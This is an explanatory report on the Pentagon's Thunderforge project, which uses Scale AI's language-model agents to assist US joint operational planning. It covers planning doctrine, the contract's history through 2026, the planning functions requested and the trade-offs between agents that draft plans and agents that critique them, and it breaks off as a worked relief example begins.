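# Thunderforge: AI agents for US military operational planning

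## How a US theater command makes a war plan

Thunderforge is a project of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys and tests commercial technology for military use. It aims to have AI agents help two US military headquarters write war plans. Those headquarters already have a planning method. Officers learn it at staff college, and it long predates language models, the kind of AI the agents run on. The method determines what a plan must contain, who must agree to it and how planners spend their time, and therefore what work the agents could do.

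### Commands and staffs

A combatant command is a headquarters that directs forces from all the US armed services, either in one region of the world or for one function, such as transport or cyber operations. Officers often call a regional command a theater command. The services recruit, train and equip people, and a combatant commander directs the forces they supply. Since the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, the chain of command has run from the President to the defense secretary to the combatant commander. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior officer, advises the President and the secretary and passes along their orders but commands no forces in the field.

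Thunderforge involves two of the regional commands. Indo-Pacific Command (INDOPACOM, reportedly renamed Pacific Command in 2026), based in Hawaii, covers an area that includes China, Taiwan and the Korean peninsula. European Command (EUCOM), based in Stuttgart, covers Europe, including Russia, and its commander also leads NATO's forces there. The largest wars either staff has to plan for would therefore be fought alongside allies against nuclear-armed states.

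Every joint headquarters divides its staff into numbered sections, with a J for "joint". The J2 handles intelligence on what the opponent has, where it is, and what the opponent is likely to do. The J3 runs current and near-term operations. The J5 writes plans for later, including for wars that may never happen. Other sections handle personnel (J1), logistics (J4) and communications (J6). A plan needs all of them, since an attack designed by the J5 may need more fuel than the J4 can deliver. So the command forms an operational planning team, usually led by a J5 officer, with members from the other sections. In the Air Command and Staff College's *Joint Campaigning* (2026), a course for mid-career officers, each student represents one function, such as intelligence or sustainment, on a practice planning team and writes a short paper telling a staff director how that function would support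 a proposed operation.

### Plans and orders

Four products recur in theater planning, and the campaign plan is the least concerned with combat. It covers what a combatant command's forces do from day to day, such as exercises, patrols and work with allies. NDU Press (2025), the publishing arm of the National Defense University, notes that military usage has shifted away from the wartime operations, such as Normandy, that the word "campaign" brings to mind. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, commanders use these campaigns to shape the region where they might have to fight.

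A concept plan and an operation plan both prepare for a particular event, such as an invasion of an ally. The concept plan is abbreviated, and planners would have to expand it before anyone could carry it out. The operation plan is complete. It describes the whole operation, includes annexes on subjects such as intelligence, logistics and communications, and lists the forces needed and the order in which they must reach the theater. The College assigns its students excerpts from a real operation plan, Central Command's 2003 plan for Iraq, that run as far as page 90.

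An operation order is a commander's directive to subordinates to carry out a specific operation, whereas an operation plan can go unused for years while the staff revises it. In a crisis, planners try to turn the closest existing plan into an order, and if none fits, they start from scratch.

According to NDU Press (2017), a staff follows the same steps whether it is writing a long-term campaign plan, preparing for a contingency or responding to a crisis under time pressure. How far planners can compress the steps depends on the situation.

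### The seven steps

A US theater command makes a war plan using the joint planning process, which is set out in Joint Publication 5-0, *Joint Planning*. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* page calls this the keystone document on joint planning, and the current edition dates from 1 July 2025. Like all joint doctrine, it is official advice, and the commander's judgment takes precedence over it. The College teaches the early steps in their joint form and the whole sequence in the Air Force's form, which MilitarySpot's *Air Force Doctrine Creates a More Lethal Force* describes as a derivative of the joint process.

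**Planning initiation** begins when the President, the defense secretary or the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs directs a command to plan, or when the commander sees a need and starts unprompted. The inputs are strategic guidance from Washington and whatever the command's intelligence staff (the J2) already knows. The commander and a few senior staff then form the planning team, set a timetable and issue the commander's initial guidance, often a page or two on how the commander sees the problem.

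**Mission analysis.** The planning team works out what the command has to do. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first step in which the staff produces its own judgments. The paper presents a test of language models on mission analysis alone, built mostly by staff of Scale AI, the lead Thunderforge contractor. The team reviews the order from higher headquarters, the intelligence picture, the list of available forces and the commander's initial guidance. It identifies the tasks the order specifies, the tasks it implies and the tasks on which success depends. It separates what the command must do from what it may not do, and facts from assumptions. It also lists what the commander still needs to know before deciding, and the risks to the mission and to the force. Finally, the team restates the mission in one sentence and briefs the commander, who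 responds with refined guidance.

One fictional crisis in *MA-Bench* shows why mission analysis takes judgment. The United States has declared a no-fly zone off Cuba to protect civilians, after Russia and China vetoed a Security Council resolution. The President has also told the military to prepare, but not carry out, plans for regime change. A staff could list both tasks correctly and still miss that visible preparations for regime change would persuade much of the world that the no-fly zone is a pretext for invasion. A mission analysis that overlooks this conflict affects every later step, because the officers who design the operation start from its conclusions.

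**Course-of-action development.** A course of action is one possible way to carry out the mission, and the planning team develops several. In the College's exercise, the students split into two teams to produce different options. They start from the restated mission and the commander's refined guidance. For each course of action, they write a narrative, sketch it on a map, set out which units work for whom, and outline how the forces would deploy and how the command would keep them supplied. Larger products follow, such as a matrix that shows what every part of the force does in each phase.

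A course of action must pass five tests before the staff spends more time on it. It must be suitable, meaning it would accomplish the mission; feasible with the forces and time available; acceptable, meaning the likely gain justifies the cost and risk; complete; and distinguishable from the other courses of action. Staffs tend to fail the last test by offering the commander one serious option and two weak variants of it.

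**Analysis and wargaming.** The planning team now plays each course of action against an opponent, usually J2 officers. The College teaches a cycle of action, reaction and counteraction. For example, if the plan moves tanker aircraft forward to an island base, the officer playing the enemy might fire missiles at the runway. The operations officer then disperses the tankers to three smaller fields, and the logistics officer finds that two of those fields have no fuel storage. The team records the shortfall and either changes the course of action or notes the risk. The wargame produces a refined set of options, a list of their weaknesses and the points in the operation at which the commander would have to make a decision.

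To compare the courses of action, the staff rates each one against criteria that the commander has approved, such as speed, risk to the force or the burden on allies. Officers rate the options separately, not against each other, to keep a favorite from becoming the standard for the rest. The staff then uses the ratings and the wargame's findings to recommend a course of action. The ranking can depend on how the criteria are weighted, so a commander needs to see the weights as well as the totals to understand the recommendation.

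**Approval.** The planning team briefs the commander, who picks a course of action, changes it, combines two, or sends the staff back to do more work. For a major plan, the commander does not choose alone. Earlier doctrine, excerpted in The Lightning Press' *Joint Operation Planning*, provides for reviews during planning in which military and civilian leaders discuss the options, to produce a plan that the President and the defense secretary can use.

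**Plan or order development.** The J5 and the planning team develop the chosen course of action into a full plan or order. Subordinate headquarters for land, sea and air write their own supporting plans, other sections draft the annexes, and transport planners check whether ships and aircraft can deliver the forces in the planned sequence. An order has five standard paragraphs: situation, mission, execution, logistics and command arrangements. College students finish their first run through the process by writing a warning order, a short early order that lets units begin to prepare.

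Doctrine also groups this work into four planning functions, which the 2025 edition calls strategic guidance analysis, concept development, plan development and plan evaluation. In the older text reproduced in The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning Process (JPP)*, initiation and mission analysis fall under strategic guidance, and the four steps from course-of-action development to approval make up concept development. Evaluation has no step of its own and continues for as long as the plan exists, because forces move, bases close and opponents buy new missiles.

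### Why it takes so long

The DIU described joint planning as "complex, time-consuming, and resource-intensive" in the solicitation quoted in DefenseScoop's *DIU wants to buy generative AI tech for Thunderforge initiative*. It said planners have to synthesize large amounts of information from diverse sources, weigh several courses of action and write detailed plans and orders, often under time pressure.

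Planning takes time partly because officers have a lot to read. Planning experts modeled the document packets in *MA-Bench* on what a staff would receive. The packets run up to 243,000 characters, or roughly 40,000 words, for mission analysis alone. The documents conflict in places and some reports are unconfirmed, so officers cannot simply extract the answers.

The steps also overlap and repeat. The College describes the relation between the first two as iterative, recursive and concurrent, because what the staff learns in mission analysis sends it back to the guidance it started from. Later, if a wargame shows that an assumption about access to an ally's airfields was wrong, the team may have to reopen mission analysis and rebuild every option that relied on those airfields. The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning and Execution Community (JPEC)* describes headquarters at several levels planning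 concurrently and in parallel, which reduces waiting but means that a change at the top can undo work already done below.

Much of the remaining delay is clerical. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, published an account of staffs circulating copies of a plan that do not update one another, so officers work from different versions. In joint planning, several organizations do this at once, which leads to duplicated work and errors. The account is plausible, but it introduces a software tool meant to fix the problem, so its writers had some reason to overstate it. Two officers, Rich Farnell and Kira Coffey, argue in the Belfer Center's *AI's New Frontier in War Planning* that AI agents could save "hundreds of man-hours" in each planning cycle by writing and sending out the orders that follow from a decision. They cite no source for the number, which is best read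 as an experienced guess about where the tedious work is.

It is harder to establish how long planning takes than why it is slow. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say a planning team needs a week or more to write a mission analysis brief. They mention this in passing, to explain why they collected no human-written briefs for comparison, and cite no measurements. The two-year figure in circulation for a major plan, from start to finish, comes from Scale AI, a vendor whose product looks better if the existing process seems slow. This report has no independent evidence for that figure, which should carry no more weight than a sales estimate.

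If each of the seven steps takes a week or two, the whole process would take a few months. If a major plan really takes two years, most of that time probably goes to repeated work, coordination between headquarters, planning the detailed movement of forces and waiting for senior people to review the work, with much less spent on the first draft of any one document.

### Language models and hallucination

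A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that replies to a prompt by repeatedly predicting what comes next, given the prompt and what it has already written. Its general knowledge, including published military doctrine, comes from training. Its information about a particular crisis comes mostly from documents that a user or software supplies. Language models are one kind of generative AI, the broader term in the DIU's solicitation. Generative AI also includes systems that make images, audio and video.

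A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Models hallucinate because they produce wording that is likely given their training and prompt, and a plausible but wrong figure for a port's capacity reads like a correct one. This can happen even when the right document is in the prompt.

A planning staff's method depends on keeping facts and assumptions apart. When officers label something an assumption, they must keep checking it and consider what they would do if it proved false. The graders in *MA-Bench* mark a brief down when it presents a moderately confident judgment about who carried out an attack as an established fact. That error takes the judgment off the list of things to check, and the staff may then build a course of action on it.

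## The Thunderforge contract and its history from 2024 to 2026

The DIU invited companies to apply for Thunderforge on 23 August 2024, under the title "Generative AI for Joint Planning". Replies were due by 6 September. Companies could apply alone or with partners, according to MeriTalk, a trade outlet on government technology. The DIU wanted software to help staffs digest documents, draft plans and wargame courses of action. DefenseScoop reported that it was looking for companies with authorization to work on classified networks and employees with top secret clearances. It would favor products already running at Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's rating for cloud systems that hold secret information. That preference suited Scale AI, a San Francisco company that began by labeling training data for other firms' AI systems. In 2023 it had put a language-model product called Donovan on a classified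 network for the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps.

### How the DIU buys a prototype

The DIU ran the competition as a commercial solutions opening, a standing invitation under which it posts short descriptions of military problems and companies propose products that might solve them. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Commercial Solutions Opening* (2026) gives the current rules, but it replaced a 2020 edition in March 2026, so bidders for Thunderforge may have faced somewhat different terms.

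A company first sends a brief of about five pages or fifteen slides. The DIU judges each brief without ranking it against the others and invites some of the companies to pitch. At the pitch, a company gives a rough price and schedule and explains what limits it would put on the government's use of its intellectual property. The DIU then asks the companies it prefers for a full proposal, with a statement of work and a total price. Companies normally bear their own costs up to this point. Everything they submit must be unclassified, so a bidder can't show how its tool would handle a real war plan.

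The winner signs an other transaction agreement, which Congress lets the Pentagon use for prototypes instead of an ordinary procurement contract. Officials negotiate the terms, including payment, directly with the company, and they can adopt commercial practice where the law allows it. The law favors firms that do little traditional defense work, and if none plays a significant part in the project, the contractor generally has to pay a third of the cost.

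Under these rules, a prototype can be a pilot or a demonstration that a tool is useful in operations, as well as an early test model. A headquarters can therefore run a prototype on its own networks, with its own officers using it, for as long as the agreement lasts. Thunderforge can still be a prototype when Scale or a news outlet describes it as "deployed".

The DIU told bidders in the Thunderforge solicitation that a successful prototype could lead to a production contract, that other parts of the Defense Department could use that contract, and that it "could be significantly larger" than the prototype agreement. Under the opening's rules, the government can negotiate the production contract with the company that built the prototype without holding a new competition. The companies that replied in those two weeks of 2024 were therefore in effect competing for both contracts, and companies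 that did not reply may not get another chance to bid.

Under the rules, the program manager and the agreements officer, who signs for the government, decide whether a prototype has succeeded. They must state in writing that it met its key technical goals, satisfied the measures of success in the agreement, or produced an unexpectedly good result that justifies production. They can declare one part of a prototype successful and move it into production while work on the rest continues, which suits software because a contractor can deliver it in pieces. The weakness is that these officials have usually been running the project, and outsiders cannot check their decision because Thunderforge's measures of success are not public.

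The Thunderforge agreement must let the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, examine the companies' records if total payments exceed $5 million. The DIU did not disclose the agreement's value, so the public cannot tell whether this requirement applies.

### The award of March 2025

In the six months between the deadline and the award, the Pentagon's interest in generative AI for planning grew. In December 2024 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which coordinates AI work across the Defense Department, closed Task Force Lima, its study of generative AI. The CDAO and the DIU also set up a small team to run pilots in the areas the task force had identified. The CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* lists operational planning as one of those areas.

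INDOPACOM was already using a language model a month before Scale had a Thunderforge contract. In February 2025 its commander, Admiral Samuel Paparo, told a conference in Honolulu that his was "an AI-enabled headquarters now", according to Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia*. He said the model was helping commanders make decisions and that his staff were spreading its use through the headquarters. Later accounts of AI at INDOPACOM are therefore not necessarily about Thunderforge.

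On 5 March 2025 the DIU announced that it had awarded Scale the prototype contract. As prime contractor, Scale holds the agreement with the government and leads the other companies. Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025) describes the project as the Defense Department's flagship program for AI in military planning and the department's first attempt to build AI agents into its workflows. Both descriptions are Scale's own, and the second is hard to check from outside.

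Scale supplies the agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools, such as a document search or a simulation, and take several steps toward a goal without a new prompt for each. Scale also contributes its expertise in testing and evaluating generative AI, according to MeriTalk reporter Lisbeth Perez. Scale therefore helps evaluate the agents it builds, which makes tests by others more valuable.

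Anduril, a defense technology company, supplies its Lattice software. Scale calls Lattice infrastructure for modeling and simulation, and says Anduril is connecting Scale's language-model capability to it. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* describes it as a data-sharing system, and Defense One describes it as software that combines data from drones and other sensors. Lattice may well do all of this, but simulation matters most for planning, because a language model can describe a course of action fluently without calculating whether the ships would arrive in time.

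Microsoft supplies language models, and Breaking Defense reported that Scale would also provide some of its own. Scale did not name a model in its award notice. It later said that each of its agents draws on a range of models, in a passage that appears in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*. Readers of a published test of a particular model therefore cannot tell whether the result applies to Thunderforge.

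Google's role is the least certain. The claim that it is on the team rests on a statement by Alexandr Wang, then Scale's chief executive. Scale's award notice names only Anduril and Microsoft, but it introduces them with the word "including", and Breaking Defense reported that the project had other subcontractors that neither Scale nor the DIU had yet disclosed, so Google could be one of them. There is no public record of what Google would supply.

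The price is not public either. Futurism's *AI Agent of Warfare*, citing CNBC, called the award a "multimillion-dollar deal", which could mean $3 million or $90 million. The Mack Institute, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, included Thunderforge on a short list of high-profile AI contracts even though its overall value is unspecified. Its researchers reasoned that prototype agreements with the largest AI developers could lead to valuable awards later. Most press coverage has also judged the project's importance by what it might become.

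The DIU said that INDOPACOM and EUCOM would get the system first and use it to develop campaigns, allocate resources across a theater and make strategic assessments. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*, the DIU already had people embedded at both headquarters to help with technology problems. If the system met expectations, the DIU planned to extend it to the other combatant commands. Neither DefenseScoop nor Perez reported when that would happen or what the expectations were.

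### Scale's other Pentagon money

In June 2025, three months after the award, Meta bought a 49% non-voting stake in Scale for more than $14 billion. Wang left to join Meta, and Jason Droege replaced him as chief executive. Francis deSouza has held the post since July 2026, so Thunderforge's prime contractor has had three chief executives in under eighteen months. Scale remains a separate company, but Meta develops its own language models and so has a commercial interest in which models Scale's customers use.

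The large sums that press reports attach to Scale's military work come from an agreement separate from Thunderforge. In September 2025 Scale signed a five-year deal with the CDAO worth up to $100 million. Kathryn Harris (2025), in *From Prototype to Production*, described it as the outcome of two and a half years of prototype agreements with that office. The DIU was not a party. The $100 million is the most the Pentagon can spend under the agreement, and it has no duty to spend that much. The first firm commitment was $40.7 million for preparing Pentagon data for use by AI systems, according to Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon* (2025).

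In May 2026 the CDAO raised the ceiling to $500 million. Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) called this a $500 million contract, so the ceiling could easily be mistaken for money already spent. Dan Tadross, who leads Scale's public sector business, told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had been "pushing the limits" of the original agreement. Neither he nor Scale gave a total for the orders so far.

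Harris (2026), who heads Scale's defense business, announced the increase in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million*. She explained that any part of the Defense Department can send money to a central contracting office and start its own project with Scale without a new competition. The CDAO pays part of the cost. She listed customers in the Army, Navy and Marine Corps, the defense agencies and the defense secretary's office, but no combatant command, and she did not mention Thunderforge. Gokmen (2026), reporting for Anadolu Agency, likewise treated Thunderforge as separate work that Scale does for the DIU.

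The CDAO agreement covers every product that Scale sells, so a command could use it to order planning agents. Thunderforge might then become a lasting program without ever getting a production contract under its own name, and its cost would be hidden in the agreement's larger total. Neither Scale nor the Pentagon has announced such an order.

A $250 million figure can cause the same confusion. Scale won a purchase agreement of that size with the government in 2022, two years before the Thunderforge solicitation, and the Mack Institute mentions it in the same sentence as Thunderforge.

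### The 2026 strategy and neighboring projects

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo. According to Gokmen, he wanted to spread AI through the department and remove what he saw as bureaucratic obstacles. The CDAO lists seven "pace-setting projects" meant to show the new speed. One, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it.

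Agent Network therefore includes the work Thunderforge was already doing and extends well beyond it. The DIU said in 2025 that Thunderforge would improve how the military "prepares for and executes operations", but the first uses it named were all planning and assessment. The CDAO's list does not include Thunderforge. The public record does not show whether Agent Network will absorb, fund or compete with the older project. The question matters for the two commands because an agent that helps draft a campaign plan needs different safeguards from one that helps direct strikes, and a single program might give both the same ones.

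Hegseth's orders on data may affect planning agents more directly. He gave the head of each service and component 30 days to send the CDAO a catalog of their data, including intelligence data, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Breaking Defense had reported at the time of the Thunderforge award that the information planners need is scattered across aging, incompatible computer systems, and that staff officers spend hundreds of hours pulling it together. Agents face the same problem, since one that cannot get the current figure for fuel stocks at a port has to use an old figure or guess. The catalogs would show the CDAO what data exists, but planning tools would still need access to it.

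The strategy also gave commands more alternatives to Thunderforge. GenAI.mil, another of the seven projects, gives personnel across the department access to commercial models such as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. In May 2026 the Pentagon completed deals with Nvidia, Microsoft, Reflection AI and Amazon Web Services to expand AI use on classified networks, Gokmen reported. Experience on those networks had set Scale apart in 2024, but by 2026 more companies could claim it. A staff officer who only wants a summary of a long document has little need for a special planning system, so Thunderforge is worth its cost only if it can do things a general chat assistant cannot.

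The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) sought another planning-related product in 2026. *All Players*, a DIU call for proposals due on 8 June, says the department lacks the ability to rehearse, validate and revise operation plans at the scale and speed of modern war. The call is for flight simulation equipment, which suggests that this statement was not a judgment on Thunderforge, by then under contract for over a year. The DIU asked for cockpits that technicians can reconfigure for different fighter aircraft, headsets, and software to control the flow of data between classification levels. The aim is for a hundred or more people to fight a practice battle in one shared simulation, possibly at a new training center at Elmendorf in Alaska.

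A simulation like this could expose faults in a plan that agents had helped write, such as a refueling schedule that crews cannot keep. But the DIU's call did not mention Thunderforge, and it offered new prototype agreements with separate funding and a separate route to production.

### Where the project stood in October 2026

The clearest sign that Thunderforge was still unfinished ten months after the award comes from Scale. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) urged the Pentagon to make "the prototype systems of today" a permanent part of its arsenal, but wrote that Thunderforge's agents "will be designed to" run thousands of simulations overnight to test courses of action. Tadross and his co-author Jared Jonker were promoting the company's work and had good reason to present the simulations as finished if they were. Bryce Goodman, who leads the project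 for the DIU as a contractor, has also acknowledged that it faces significant research challenges, including hallucination.

By the autumn Scale was making stronger claims. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page on Defense One's website, advertised an eBook with "real-world results" from Thunderforge at both commands. On 6 October 2026 *Media Monitor* (2026), a short item on the site Newsroom America, summarized a Breaking Defense piece that described the technology as in use across both commands. That piece promotes the same eBook and gives the same 36% figure for faster planning, so it probably repeats Scale's account and adds little independent confirmation. The 36% figure comes from a controlled test and does not measure how many officers at the two headquarters use the agents.

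Based on these sources, some version of Thunderforge probably runs at both INDOPACOM and EUCOM, but it is unclear whether planners use it on real operation plans, on exercise material or only in trials. Letting the agents draft an annex to a real plan would mean relying on them far more than trying them on a fictional crisis, because the staff has to answer for what the annex contains.

There is no public record of a production contract for Thunderforge, or of the written finding of success that officials would have to make first. This is only weak evidence about whether a contract exists, because the DIU could have moved part of the system into production without publicity, or an order could have gone through the CDAO agreement. But Scale promptly announced both of its CDAO deals, and it would probably also have announced a production contract for what it calls a flagship program, unless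 the Pentagon asked it not to.

The simplest explanation is that the prototype is still running. Under the DIU's current rules, a prototype should generally last no more than 24 months. If the Thunderforge agreement follows that guideline and work began at the award, the period would end by around March 2027. An undated Scale AI web page, *Scale is the AI partner for the US Public Sector*, lists Thunderforge and a perimeter security project among the company's work for military organizations that include the Air Force and the DIU.

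There is also no public evidence of the planned expansion to other commands. Scale and the news reports of October 2026 name the same two headquarters that the DIU named in March 2025. Scale wrote its eBook for leaders and planning staffs at "geographic and functional commands", which covers all the combatant commands, and the contents include advice on how to choose an AI supplier. Scale therefore seems to be still trying to win the other commands as customers.

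Especially little is public about EUCOM's part in Thunderforge. On the day of the award, its chief of staff, General Peter Andrysiak, described what the command hoped to do, calling Thunderforge "a next step" in its effort to consolidate and analyze data from across its theater, Perez reported. EUCOM has not said publicly which staff sections have used the agents, on what kind of plan, or whether officers kept what the agents wrote. The only public evidence of results at EUCOM is Scale's statement that there are some.

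## The planning tasks the agents were asked to do

The DIU described what it wanted from Thunderforge in the August 2024 solicitation and, more briefly, in the March 2025 award notice. The solicitation is the better guide because it lists specific functions, while the award notice mostly describes benefits. In the solicitation the DIU asked for generative AI in general, and in the award notice it described a system of agents. Both documents describe what the DIU hoped to buy, so the software at the two commands may not yet have every function listed.

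The 2017 edition of *Joint Planning*, a Pentagon doctrine publication, already called in its opening pages for tools that would let commands develop, review and refine plans faster.

### The functions on the list

According to *DIU Seeking Gen AI Solutions to Accelerate, Enhance DOD Joint Planning* (Smith, 2024), the DIU grouped its requirements under four headings, which cover making sense of information, writing plans, developing and wargaming courses of action, and keeping the work secure and its information reliable.

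To help planners make sense of information, the DIU wanted software that could summarize large volumes of material in many formats and find patterns and relationships in it. Breaking Defense's examples of this material include unit readiness reports, transport timetables, the loads that bridges and seaports can bear, and stockpiles of everything from ammunition to spare parts. A readiness report might, for example, have a cargo ship in dry dock until the 20th of the month, while a timetable in another file has the same ship loading ammunition on the 14th. A planner would have to compare the two documents to see the conflict. A short summary of each would probably leave out the dates, so software that only summarizes could hide the problem.

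The DIU asked for drafts of operation plans, concept plans and operation orders as part of plan development. Stars and Stripes (2025) also lists intelligence summaries. Mistakes in orders can do harm within a day, for example by sending a unit to the wrong port, while those in draft concept plans may do none for years.

Under the third heading, courses of action, the DIU wanted software that could rapidly generate possible actions "based on restraints", according to MeriTalk. In joint doctrine, a restraint is something the command may not do, such as flying over a neutral country, and a constraint is something it must do, such as holding a particular airfield. A usable option has to respect both. The software would then play each course of action against the enemy's likely moves and compare the options' advantages, disadvantages and risks.

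The DIU also asked for support with sensitivity analysis, which means changing one input at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. If one option is better than another only in good weather, the commander should know that before choosing it.

The last heading, operational security and information assurance, covers the conditions in which the tools must work. The DIU asked for tools that could adapt to networks that are "denied, degraded, intermittent, and limited", as they might be if an enemy jammed satellite links. Large language models usually run in distant data centers, so a headquarters that lost its connection would also lose access to the model. It could keep a smaller model on its own servers, but smaller models are generally less capable, so the agents might perform worst when the staff most needed them.

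The software also has to run on classified systems, and the DIU and Scale told Breaking Defense that it would handle information at several levels of classification. This is harder than running on one secret network, because an annex written for an ally must leave out anything that came from a top secret report. A language model with both shareable and top secret material in its prompt can mix them in a single sentence.

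The DIU attached conditions meant to keep people in charge of the results. DefenseScoop reported that the DIU wanted staff to be able to review, modify, refine and compare the software's output. Stars and Stripes mentions audit trails for the software's recommendations, and CDO Magazine's *US Defense Innovation Unit Seeks GenAI to Enhance Military Planning* (2024) lists explainability and traceability among the qualities the DIU would favor in a bid. Traceability is the more practical of the two because it lets an officer follow a number in a draft back to its source document and see how old that document is.

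### Which steps the DIU handed over

The DIU listed functions without tying them to the seven steps of the joint planning process, so matching the two takes some interpretation.

| Planning step | What the DIU asked the software to do | What stays with people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning initiation | Nothing specific | The whole step: leaders in Washington or the commander decide to plan |
| 2. Mission analysis | Take in and summarize material; find patterns and relationships | Separating facts from assumptions, restating the mission, the commander's guidance |
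| 3. Course-of-action development | Generate options within the limits on the command | Choosing which options deserve more work |
| 4. Analysis and wargaming | Play options against likely enemy actions; run sensitivity analysis | Judging whether the enemy's moves are realistic; changing the options |
| 5. Course-of-action comparison | Set out advantages, disadvantages and risks | Setting the criteria and their weights; making the recommendation |
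| 6. Course-of-action approval | Nothing | **The whole step: the commander decides, with civilian leaders for a major plan** |
| 7. Plan or order development | Draft operation plans, concept plans and orders | Correcting the drafts; the commander's approval of the final text |
| All steps | Work on poor networks; run on classified systems; keep audit trails | Responsibility for what the staff sends out |

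The clearest omission from the agents' tasks is the commander's approval. Admiral Paparo told the Honolulu conference that AI was "not a replacement for human decisions", Defense One reported. NBC San Diego counted eight references to speed in the DIU's release announcing the award and noted that Scale mentioned human oversight while the DIU did not highlight it. The conditions in the solicitation matter more than the tone of a press release, but they concern the software's design and do not specify how much checking officers at a headquarters must do.

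It is also unclear how much the software shapes the decision, even if the commander makes it. A commander normally chooses among the two or three options that remain after steps three to five. If agents generate those options, wargame them and write the comparison, the commander may never hear of an option the agents dropped early on. The DIU's conditions address this problem only if officers review the options the agents discarded as well as those they kept.

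The functions that news outlets reported also do not include choosing targets. Rich Farnell and Kira Coffey, the officers who argued for planning agents in the Belfer Center article, wanted agents to help rank the joint target list, which sets the order in which a command strikes. Dan Tadross of Scale told Stars and Stripes that Thunderforge would help commanders plan and would not support front-line soldiers deciding whether to use weapons. That assurance does not cover planners at headquarters, who may well write plans that include strikes.

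### The three uses the DIU named

The DIU's award notice named campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation and strategic assessment as the first uses, without defining any of them.

Campaign development probably means helping to write a peacetime campaign plan, though the phrase could also cover a wartime one. For example, if a staff were planning a year of exercises with three allied navies, an agent could draft the calendar and point out that two exercises need the same supply ship in May.

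Theater-wide resource allocation means deciding which forces and supplies go where. Commanders could ask the software how to move resources around a region most efficiently, according to Stars and Stripes. For example, a command might have twelve refueling aircraft at two bases, one of which a typhoon will close for four days. The staff must decide where to send the aircraft and which missions will go without them. Part of this is arithmetic, such as calculating how far each aircraft can fly and how much fuel it can pass on. The staff must also judge which missions matter most, which the software cannot determine from fuel data.

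Language models are weak at the arithmetic in these tasks. In *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) use Scale's earlier military product, Donovan, as a case study and find that it lacks computational and geospatial reasoning, or the ability to reason with numbers and about places and distances. Thunderforge is a different system, and Scale intends its agents to use simulations and databases for such work. The finding is still a reason to ask whether the language model or a separate program calculated the distances behind any allocation an agent proposes.

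Strategic assessment is the hardest of the three tasks to define. Paparo gave a possible example at the Honolulu conference when he said, speaking of AI in general, that it could help spot a large exercise that is really cover for an attack. An agent might compare this year's exercise with the last five and find the usual number of ships but, for the first time, field hospitals near the coast. That would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove that an attack was planned. In doctrine, though, assessment also means checking whether a campaign is working. Bob Stephenson, INDOPACOM's director of requirements and resources, described something like this when he said the command eventually wanted AI to help it see "what's going on in the fight, how we're doing", according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025). That goes beyond planning because it means following a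 war as it happens.

### Drafting a plan and criticizing one

In its solicitation, the DIU asked for software that would write plans, but later descriptions put more weight on judging them. The award notice, as Perez quoted it, refers to agents that "refine proposed courses of action" but does not specify who proposed them. In May 2025, Stephenson said his command was using a large language model "for courses-of-action assessment". An IEEE Spectrum article from later in 2025, excerpted in beSpacific, describes a system of several agents that critique war plans in different military domains, such as sea, air and cyber, and flag weaknesses that human planners have overlooked.

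The DIU still wanted the agents to draft plans. DevX's *Defense Innovation Unit launches Thunderforge AI project*, which closely follows the award notice, lists generating several courses of action among the project's aims, and in the IEEE Spectrum article Tadross spoke of planners applying their judgment to the "options generated". The agents could both draft and critique plans, and a headquarters could decide to use them only for critique.

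Criticizing a plan is a narrower task than drafting one because the plan already exists. An agent that drafts a plan has to make hundreds of choices, such as the order in which units arrive and which port they use, and many of these may go unnoticed. When an agent criticizes a plan, the planners have already made those choices and can explain them. The agent returns a list of objections, each tied to a particular part of the plan.

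Having agents criticize plans is also safer than having them write plans, mainly because mistakes in criticism are easier to see. If an agent objects that a port is too shallow for a certain ship, an officer can look up the depth, and if the agent was wrong, the officer has lost a few minutes. If an agent writes a plan around a port that is too shallow, nothing flags the error, so the officer has to think to check the depth. Officers who wrote a plan also know which parts they were unsure of, which makes them better at dealing with objections and adapting the plan when circumstances change.

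An agent that critiques plans can still do harm. It may miss a serious weakness, and the staff may take the lack of an objection as a sign that the plan is sound. It may also raise two hundred objections of which ten matter, and tired officers will stop reading before they reach those ten. If the agent offers a rewritten paragraph with each objection and the staff accepts them all, it has in effect drafted the plan, but more slowly than if it had written the plan directly.

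The DIU wanted Thunderforge because planning takes too long. An agent that drafts does some of the work officers now do by hand, but an agent that critiques adds a round of work and saves time only if it finds faults that would otherwise have forced the staff to start again later. Commands in a hurry will therefore be tempted to use agents as drafters, even though officers have the least time to check a draft during a crisis.

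The doubts about drafting go beyond individual errors. An article in Military Strategy Magazine questions whether language models in their current role suit operational and strategic planning, and whether staffs of agents built only on language models are acceptable for the art of war, as distinct from its science. The science includes working out how many trucks a division needs, while the art includes deciding what would make an opponent give up. An agent that criticizes plans can stay mostly within the science by checking quantities, dates and contradictions, but an agent that drafts a whole course of action can't limit itself in that way.

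### A worked example: relief for an island

A small, fictional operation with round numbers shows where these functions fit and how a plan can go wrong. A cyclone has struck an island, and the commander has to get 2,000 tons of food, tents and water equipment ashore by the end of day 10. The staff has these inputs:

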